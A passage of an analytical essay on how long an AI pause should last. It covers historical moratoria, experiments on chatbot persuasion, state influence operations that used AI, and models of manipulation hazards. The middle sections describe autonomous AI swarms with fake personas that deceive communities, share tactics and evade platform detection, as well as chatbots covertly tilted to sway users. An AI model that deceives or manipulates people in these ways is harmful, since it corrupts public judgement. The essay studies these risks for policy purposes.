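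The results from Chen and colleagues and from Kapoor and his co-authors support part of this worry, because AI did much better where a test could check its work. Neither study was about philosophy, however. Davidson replies that AI systems have been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far, but agrees that AI won't speed up a field it can't do properly.

Researchers could test this by collecting arguments that philosophers once accepted but now agree contain a mistake. They could check whether a model trained only on writing from before the mistake was found can find it, and whether the model also reports mistakes in arguments that have held up. A poor score would be a strong reason not to rely on the model, though a good score would not prove that it could settle new questions.

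Another participant in the discussion argued, more practically, that AI advice could help in a crisis without being perfect, because the people in control of AI will be politicians and executives rather than careful philosophers, and they may have little time to think. The advice would only have to improve on their unaided judgement. Dai replies that different systems may tell different leaders what they want to hear. He sees some promise in AI that is good at strategy, which could tell people which questions to ask, but leaders would still need some reason to trust it.

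This disagreement also affects when to pause. Davidson thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause just after GPT-4, and he prefers to wait for better AI help. Dai would pause now and use the time to improve AI's philosophical ability, so that later systems could help with these problems as much as they help with coding. Both plans need AI that reasons well about questions whose answers are hard to check. If models gain this ability anyway as they improve, Davidson's later pause looks better. If developers have to work on it deliberately, an early pause might be the best chance to do so, although they would have weaker models to work with.

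### What past moratoria achieved

Scientists and governments have stopped other dangerous work before they knew how or when it could resume. Four well-known cases ended in different ways.

| What stopped | How long the stop lasted | What ended or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | About seven months | Scientists agreed on safety precautions |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, from November 1958 | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing; a partial ban followed in 1963 |
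| US government funding for some gain-of-function research, from October 2014 | Just over three years | Officials introduced a new review process |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, from March 2011 | Planned for three months, but became permanent | Parliament voted to phase out nuclear power |

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the likely danger. For example, researchers could use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory. Official American guidelines followed in June 1976, about two years after the moratorium began.

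Many people would like an AI pause to go this way, but the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. There were few of them, and they had little money at stake. They also already knew a good deal about keeping microbes in a laboratory, so they could agree on which precautions to use without having to invent a new science of containment.

The nuclear case is closer to the problem between the United States and China. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they couldn't agree on inspections. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the next month.

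Barnett counts the nuclear testing moratorium as a temporary one that turned into a lasting ban, but this leaves out its collapse before the 1963 treaty. The treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Its final negotiations took less than two weeks, partly because the countries gave up on banning underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The scare and the narrower request produced the agreement, rather than the almost three years without testing.

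Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. In 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and two other viruses, and asked an expert board to advise on the risks. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a process for reviewing risky projects before funding them. Officials then thought they were ready to resume funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to dangerous gain-of-function funding and called for stricter oversight.

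The German government suspended reactors after the Fukushima disaster to allow time for a safety review. The reviewers found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima. But the government also asked an ethics commission whether the country should use nuclear power at all, and the commission recommended giving it up within ten years. The last reactors closed in April 2023. A pause can therefore become permanent despite fairly reassuring technical findings if the public uses the time to reconsider whether it wants the technology.

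In both cases where the work restarted under new rules, someone was assigned early in the pause to write them. The biologists who called for the DNA moratorium also asked for an official committee and an international meeting. The 2014 funding pause came with a plan for reviewing the risks. An AI pause would be more likely to end well if, on the first day, governments appointed and funded a body to write the new rules.

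Four famous cases can't show how long an AI pause would need to last. They show only how long people took, and political pressure may have made them finish too early or too late. It is also impossible to tell how much the stops helped, since biologists might have written similar guidelines by 1976 while continuing their experiments. None of these technologies could improve itself or help people think about the rules for it. Nobody involved had to answer a question as hard as how to control a system more intelligent than its designers, so the two or three years that were enough for biology may be far too short for AI.

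## How powerful AI-driven influence operations are now

Collective judgement can get better or worse during a pause. Governments and their contractors already use AI in influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to change what many people believe or do. The size of the threat depends on how persuasive a model is in one conversation, how cheaply an operator can use it on millions of people, and whether real campaigns change beliefs or votes. The evidence so far that models can win arguments is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has used them to swing an election.

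### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Compared with that group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted ratings by almost 12 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by nine.

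Models persuaded people more through conversation than through a single written message. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. Offering facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to a person's own moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

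The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, accuracy fell because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

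Opinions about policy may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around ten points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. The American effect is still much smaller than the shifts on policy, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

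### Models against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that compared human persuaders with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The humans ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

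| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters were not significantly more persuasive after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

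AI seems to win mostly because it writes more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

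The advantage also held when small amounts of real money were at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about seven. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote, but it is stronger evidence of persuasion than an answer on a questionnaire.

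### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the effect does not last. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy statements. The shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who had talked to an AI, and from 7.3 points to 0.4 among those who had talked to a human, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

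These results suggest that most of the persuasive effect fades within the first month or two, but a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. Researchers also tried to persuade each person only once or a few times, so nobody yet knows whether a model that talked to the same person every week could maintain the effect or even increase it.

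### One operator and thousands of personas

AI makes persuasion cheap as well as effective. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments had six AI replies, totalling about 1,800 words. If the computing for one conversation costs ten cents, a million conversations cost $100,000. Paying people to hold a million 14-minute conversations would cost £2.8 million at £12 an hour, the rate for the least skilled human persuaders in the study, excluding training and supervision.

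An operator can also make many fake people appear to agree with one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that could do this with little human help. An older botnet posts the same message from many accounts, so a platform can find the copies and delete them. In a swarm, each agent would have its own identity, memory and way of writing, and might spend weeks in a gardening group before mentioning politics. The agents would share which arguments had worked and adjust their approach.

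False consensus is a greater danger in this case than any single argument. People reasonably treat agreement among many independent neighbours as evidence. If one operator is behind all of those neighbours, their agreement is worthless as evidence, but a reader can't easily tell. The persuasion experiments did not test this because each participant talked to one partner at a time.

Swarms of this kind are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October study of the risks for Africa, finds that the components already exist, including memory, planning and consistent personas, but that nobody has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes swarms from coordinated fake personas that people still direct, and most known cases are of the less advanced, human-directed kind. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)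 describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States. They asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer to criticise American policy.

The closest thing to evidence of a more automated system is in leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to a discussion on Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates durable fake personas. They also mention operations aimed at Hong Kong and at Taiwan's 2024 election. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a contractor has reason to impress its customers.

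Even a very good swarm has to reach people, and platforms can make that harder by demanding proof of identity, limiting new accounts and removing networks they discover. But operators can adapt. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, pointed out that operators can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderators, as reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

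### What real campaigns have gained from AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news site. The site adopted AI partway through its life, which let researchers compare its work before and after. It roughly doubled its output after it began using AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles as persuasive as the older ones.

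So AI made this propaganda easier to produce without making it worse. The study does not show that the site changed its actual readers' beliefs, or that doubling the number of articles doubled its readership. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), similarly found that the clearest gains from AI across several campaigns were in speed and scale, rather than in the sophistication researchers had expected.

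OpenAI regularly publishes reports on influence campaigns that used its models, and rates how far each one spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a campaign rated 1 stays within a single community or platform, while one rated 6 leads to a policy response or violence. None of the first five campaigns it reported scored above 2. Two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 scored 1 and 2, and CyberScoop found little evidence that anyone outside their own networks paid attention. One of them used fake American personas to stir up opposition in an existing debate about AI data centres.

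OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns that did much better. OpenAI rated an Iranian campaign 4 and a Russian one 5, the highest score it has given.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented leader, Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The claim spread far enough that the government publicly denied it. Fake recordings of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians also spread.

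It is unclear how much AI contributed to this success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, did much of the centre's published research themselves. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

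The Iranian campaign allows a more direct comparison because its operators tried two methods at once. They used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and they generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, including one outlet with almost two million Facebook followers. The comments got few likes, views or replies.

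OpenAI found that an earlier Chinese campaign's social media posts also drew very little genuine engagement, although its operators placed long articles in Latin American newspapers and websites, perhaps by paying for them. AI has made comments almost free to write, but getting people to read them is still hard, and the campaigns that spread did so through people or outlets that already had an audience.

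### The 2026 American midterms

Before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Kremlin had authorised new influence operations, some of which used AI-generated disinformation, according to a New York Times report summarised in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that Russia was the most aggressive of the three countries. Officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan whole campaigns, but it was unclear whether any was doing so.

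The best-documented case is a video that appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video, which was probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

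The accusation then spread in a newer way, through chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating it the following morning. No reliable source had yet rebutted it, so the chatbots found little besides the false story. The Russians may not have planned this, but it again gave them an audience that someone else had built. A person who would distrust an anonymous video may well trust the same claim when a search engine gives it as an answer. In a survey of American voters that Xinhua cites, about two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary.

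American campaigns also used AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 elections. Most were ordinary adverts made with a new tool, so the total is better evidence of how campaigns now produce adverts than of covert influence. Some were still deceptive, including one that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

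All of this evidence dates from before the votes were counted. It shows what people saw, but nobody has yet shown that what they saw changed a result.

### Why laboratory effects may overstate the threat

An influence operation's hardest problem is getting people to take part, which the experiments solved by paying them. Participants in the 2026 experiments spent a median of 14 minutes per conversation. Few people would give a stranger online that much time, and those who would may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

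Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If an operator got 1% of a country's voters into conversations as effective as those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion across the country would shift by about 0.13 points at first, and about 0.02 points of that would remain several months later. To shift it by a full point, the operator would need to reach about 8% of voters just before the vote. Opponents can also use the same models to argue the other way.

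A company that tilted its chatbot's answers, or a government that forced it to, would avoid most of these limits. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, willingly and at length, so neither would need to find an audience or create fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give a great deal of power to whoever builds and controls it, even if everyone has equal access. Nobody has documented a covert campaign of this kind on a major chatbot, but the laboratory results probably apply better to one than to persuasion by a stranger on social media.

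### Why known campaigns may understate it

Investigators mostly catch careless operators. OpenAI can monitor how people use its own models, but not models they have downloaded and run on their own computers, which a competent operator would have good reason to prefer. GoLaxy's system became public only because somebody leaked documents about it, so there may well be other systems that remain unknown.

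The American government is also doing less to detect foreign influence operations than it used to. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the State Department, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about these operations. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) found that cooperation with states and industry had weakened further before the midterms. Officials could therefore report fewer campaigns simply because fewer of them are looking.

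Some of the evidence may instead overstate how well these operations work. Much of what OpenAI knows about the Russian campaign comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and people whose budget is at stake tend to describe their work as a success. The denials and fact-checks in Bolivia and Ecuador are more reliable because other people wrote them, but they show only that a claim spread, not that people believed it. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

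The reasonable estimate for late 2026 lies between what the two kinds of evidence suggest. AI has made influence operations cheaper and somewhat more effective, and a few have caused real confusion for days at a time. There is no good evidence that any of them has changed the result of a national election or shifted a whole population's beliefs for long. The uncertainty is much larger on the high side, because investigators would be likely to miss a successful covert campaign.

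### Whether better models persuade better

Larger models do persuade people more, but the gain is modest. The next table shows how much different changes added in the 2025 experiments.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.5 |
| Special training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
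| Special training for persuasion, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. That training difference had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in computing power would, which is 3.2 points on the researchers' trend line. Among models that companies had refined in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

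For the special training, researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to teach one model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about six points to about nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

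The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved people by around 13 or 14 points, compared with almost 12 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The 2026 experiments used different issues and always used the most effective kind of prompt, so even this small rise may have little to do with better models. The newer models also fell short of the roughly 16 points estimated in 2025 for a model whose training and prompt were both optimised for persuasion. But nobody has published a comparable experiment with GPT-6 Astra, which is considerably more capable than GPT-5.4, so these results don't cover the current frontier. A more knowledgeable model could also make just as many claims while keeping them accurate, which would make its persuasion more useful to an honest campaigner and harder to rebut.

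Running a swarm takes different abilities from persuading someone in one conversation. An AI would have to keep hundreds of identities consistent for months, notice which communities were receptive, avoid detection and change its plan when something failed. These abilities have improved most as models have become better agents. Operators already use AI to help with planning, and DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A pause would probably do more to hold back autonomous swarms than to limit persuasion in single conversations, because anyone can keep tuning existing open models to be more persuasive.

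## How influence risks change the length of a pause

Influence operations affect the length of a pause in four ways, not all in the same direction. People can keep running operations with existing models during a pause, which makes waiting riskier and favours a shorter one. Operations can damage public judgement, so that society takes longer to become ready. People can also use them to block the pause, end it early or prolong it. And if stronger models would be much more persuasive, a pause is more valuable because it delays everyone's access to that power.

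### Danger that continues during the wait

A pause on training would leave today's chatbots and downloadable models in use, so the Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America could have done the same work during one. Any lasting harm from such campaigns is a state hazard, because it builds up with each year of waiting.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that AI just short of superintelligence could destabilise people's "collective epistemic systems", the ways a society works out what is true, such as journalism, science and open debate. He also lists new bioweapons, drone swarms and war as dangers. If death rates change sharply when such AI appears, he expects them to rise, because new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives. He counts this as a reason to keep a pause short once AI has reached that level.

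In his model, doubling the background hazard to 5% a year shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6 if the starting risk is 80%. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, because he assumes that safety research slows down so much at that point that ending the pause then was already best.

Bostrom's hazard is a death rate, however, and most people who believe a false story do not die as a result. Influence operations belong in his calculation only if they lead to deaths or a similarly permanent loss, such as a government that can never be removed. His warning also applies mainly to a late pause, when very capable systems already exist. The hazard would be smaller during an early pause because systems would be less capable.

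### A yearly discount on one's own values

In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), a forum writer who posts as trevor takes the argument further, saying that people should expect someone to tamper with their values at some unknown time and should apply a yearly discount to allow for it. A plan that depends on people still wanting the same things in ten years is then worth less than it seems.

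The argument starts from weaknesses in the human mind. In a "clown attack", someone makes foolish people the most visible supporters of an idea so that others avoid it for fear of losing status. Social media companies can watch how millions of people react to different combinations of posts, and software can test many combinations and repeat the ones that move people in a chosen direction, even if nobody understands why they work. trevor concludes that the discount is too large to ignore over a decade of rapid AI progress, and that people who push for a pause would be obvious targets.

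At a discount of 2% a year, the chance that a group still holds its original aims would be 82% after ten years, 60% after 25 and 36% after 50. On these numbers, manipulation hardly matters to a pause of a year or two but is a serious problem for one that lasts decades.

trevor also makes much stronger claims, including that governments deliberately use clown attacks and that intelligence agencies have probably had powerful tools for steering thought for years. These claims are unproven. The essay offers no leaked document, insider or measurement of such a programme. It argues instead that the tools would be easy to build and would work only in secret, so that a world with them would look much like a world without them. That also means that today's world is no evidence for them. The burden of proof then falls, in trevor's view, on anyone who thinks people's minds are safe, but nobody could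 meet a standard like that.

One reader objected at the time that "basically nothing in it is true" and that people are far more robust than software. A flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control, whereas junk food, which exploits a real human weakness, might make someone eat 5% more. Another thought the realistic version was a slow effect on whole populations, too weak to notice in any one person.

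When asked for a forecast, trevor gave about a 30% chance that by 2033 someone would attack the AI safety community heavily and repeatedly, and seriously damage it. That is about 3.5% a year. The public evidence so far suggests otherwise, since more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about slowing AI in July 2026.

The case for a discount doesn't depend on the secret programmes, because advertisers, political parties and governments have always tried to change what people want. But the discount should cover only changes that people would reject if they understood what caused them. Wei Dai wants a long pause partly so that people can change their minds for good reasons, and a discount that counted every change of values as a loss would include those changes too.

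### What an extra hazard does to the wait

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Nobody has measured a yearly hazard from influence operations, and 2% is a round figure chosen to show how such a hazard affects the calculation.

In the earlier example, people have a 2.5% yearly chance of dying while they wait, and the launch risk falls by 10% a year from 50%. The stopping rule then gives a wait of about nine years. If manipulation added a 2% yearly chance of a loss as bad and as permanent as death, and a successful launch would end this danger, *m* would rise from 0.025 to 0.045. People should then launch when the risk reaches 0.045/(0.105 + 0.045), or 30%, which happens after about five years.

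| Added yearly hazard | Best wait, counting people alive now | Launch risk at that point | Best wait, counting future people | Launch risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 8.5 years | 20% | 27 years | 2.8% |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 25% | 16 years | 9.5% |
| 2% | 4.9 years | 30% | 10 years | 17% |
| 5% | 1.7 years | 42% | 4.1 years | 33% |

This hazard matters most to people who count future generations. They can normally wait for decades, because the background hazard they count is only 0.1% a year in the example. An extra 0.2% a year triples that hazard and shortens their best wait by about ten years. The same increase shortens the best wait by about seven months for people who count only those alive now.

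A 2% annual hazard means an 18% chance of permanent loss within ten years, and the evidence doesn't support a figure that high. Known campaigns caused confusion for days, and most of the persuasion in experiments faded within a month or two. Temporary harm like this doesn't count toward the hazard, which covers only permanent loss. The 0.2% row seems easier to defend, though it is still a guess.

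The assumption that a launch ends the danger is equally doubtful. Under the rule, if the hazard of manipulation is above about 8% a year, people alive now should launch immediately to escape it, despite a 50% risk of killing everyone. But a superintelligence that obeyed a few people could give them a far better means of manipulating everyone else. If the danger continues after the launch, escaping it is no longer a reason to shorten the wait.

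### When public judgement gets worse

Manipulation, such as a false video about a politician, can also slow the work that a pause is for. It probably does little harm to technical safety research, but laws, treaties and public decisions are more vulnerable because they depend on what large numbers of people believe and pay attention to.

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured how much attention false stories drew. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The study followed 11 stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such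 as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both and compare the number with the weeks before. In the week after a story appeared, it took up an average of about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy.

That is a large share for an invented story, but it doesn't show that anyone believed it, since a keyword count would also include people mocking or correcting it. If each story faded after a week, the 11 stories together took up only about 1% of the conversation over the whole period. Linvill worries that politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. A legislature that spent 8% of a short pause on invented scandals would lose a few weeks of it.

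Wei Dai fears that AI may speed up the manipulation of people, along with mathematics and coding, much more than philosophy or long-term strategy. A persuasive message is easier to test than a theory of ethics, because a developer can find out within minutes whether it changed someone's answer to a question. In Dai's example with four problems, if manipulation kept the chance of solving just one of them at its initial 50%, the chance of solving all four after 20 years would be 33% instead of 59%.

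Suppose, again only as an illustration, that damaged judgement slows progress by halving *r*, the rate at which the launch risk falls.

| | Normal progress | Half the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best wait under the stopping rule | 9.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Launch risk at that point | 19% | 32% |
| Chance of living to see a safe launch | 64% | 55% |
| Wait until the launch risk is 5% | 22 years | 44 years |

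The wait under the stopping rule hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. Reaching any given level of safety takes longer, but each year of waiting also achieves less, so people should accept a higher risk. At a quarter of the normal rate, the best wait is only about a year. This isn't reassuring, because the launch at the end of the pause is far more dangerous. People who instead insist on a 5% risk limit have to wait twice as long.

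Both kinds of damage could happen together. With an extra 2% hazard and half the rate of progress, the best wait falls to about a year and a half and the launch risk at the end is 46%, so the pause would have achieved almost nothing.

If readiness erodes as fast as it grows, no pause is long enough. The launch risk stays at 50%, so a pause that lasts until the risk falls to 5% would never end. Much weaker erosion can have the same effect. Suppose readiness grows at the normal rate, but society loses 5% of its accumulated gains each year as agreements weaken and people lose trust in experts. The launch risk would level off at about 6%, just above the 5% limit. A conditional pause therefore needs regular checks on whether readiness is still rising, because waiting longer will not lower the risk once readiness has stopped rising.

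### Campaigns aimed at the decision

A decision about pausing AI would affect trillions of dollars and the balance of power between countries, so many people would have reason to interfere with it. Some already try to sway decisions about AI. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes people who used ChatGPT to write posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They were probably staff of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. A separate network spread false claims that criminals had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

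OpenAI compares this with Chinese campaigns in 2022 against Western companies that were trying to mine or process rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, outside China. One target was Lynas Rare Earths, which planned a processing plant in Texas. The comparison suggests that the operators pick industries that matter to Beijing's economic plans, and AI is now one of them. OpenAI is not neutral, since it builds data centres and was itself a target, but it still reported that neither campaign gained much real engagement.

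Later claims of Chinese influence had little more evidence to support them. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had urged Americans to oppose data centres, but also that polls already showed widespread opposition. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reported that a Clemson researcher found that most of the bots X blamed had no engagement.

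False accusations of foreign influence can do harm too. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes a protest in Utah against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were working for the Chinese government, but later said he had none. He now faces a defamation suit. Richards also examined a security company's analysis of foreign activity in the debate and found that most of that activity was reposts of genuine American journalism. Calling opponents foreign agents is easier than answering their arguments, so campaigners for a pause should expect similar accusations.

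The AI industry itself also spends money on politics, much of it openly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. This is legal campaign spending rather than the covert operation the title might suggest, although some of the groups do not have to name their donors. The donors also have different aims. One of them is Anthropic, whose chief executive has proposed laws to slow development.

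Paid posts that hide their sponsor come closer to a covert operation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by an industry watchdog, identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles about AI. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Only three took a cautious or pro-safety line. The evidence is indirect, mainly tracking links that the posts shared, and the marketing company behind the links declined to comment. Most of the posts were not labelled as advertisements.

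Efforts to influence a pause do not all push its length in the same direction. A foreign rival would gain most from a long American pause that it did not have to join, while a company that sells chips would prefer no pause or a short one. Such influence therefore makes the length harder to predict, but not clearly longer or shorter.

Influence risks also affect what kind of pause is safest. PauseAI's condition of democratic consensus is easier to manipulate than a count of chips in a monitored data centre. Governments can gauge public opinion by polling a random sample of voters, which is harder to flood with fake accounts than a comment section. A forged recording could also undermine an international pause by convincing one country that the other was cheating. In Gan's main example, a country has at least seven months to respond to cheating while the agreement holds, which is plenty of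 time to check a recording if its leaders are willing to wait for the inspectors.

### Whether a pause would hold persuasion back

A pause is more valuable if stronger models would make manipulation much worse. Suppose today's models create a hazard of 0.2% a year, which adds up to about 1.8% over a nine-year pause. If companies kept improving their models over the same period and the hazard doubled every two years, the total would be nearly 12%. If the hazard grew by only 10% a year, the total would be about 2.8%. Holding capability still would therefore remove between one and ten percentage points of risk, depending on the growth rate, which nobody knows. By the same reasoning, a pause would reduce risk more than a slowdown of the same length, because models would keep getting more persuasive during the slowdown.

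The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues point to slow growth in how persuasive models are in single conversations, and suggest that a company's training methods matter more than the size of its model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) fits this pattern. It found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, so frontier models from different companies can differ considerably in persuasiveness.

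A pause would matter more for autonomous swarms. No one has found them in wide use yet, so a pause that began soon might prevent this threat rather than just stop it from growing.

Of the four routes, attempts to influence the decision have the best evidence. Investigators have found covert campaigns about AI policy, and the Clemson study shows that a campaign can change what people discuss. Influence operations would almost certainly continue during a pause, but there is no good evidence that they create a large permanent hazard. Slower growth in readiness is plausible, though nobody has measured it. Persuasiveness appears to increase only modestly with capability, except in agents. On this evidence, influence risks are a weak reason to cut a pause from nine years to five, but a much better reason to protect the process by which governments decide to start and end it.

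### What defences would change

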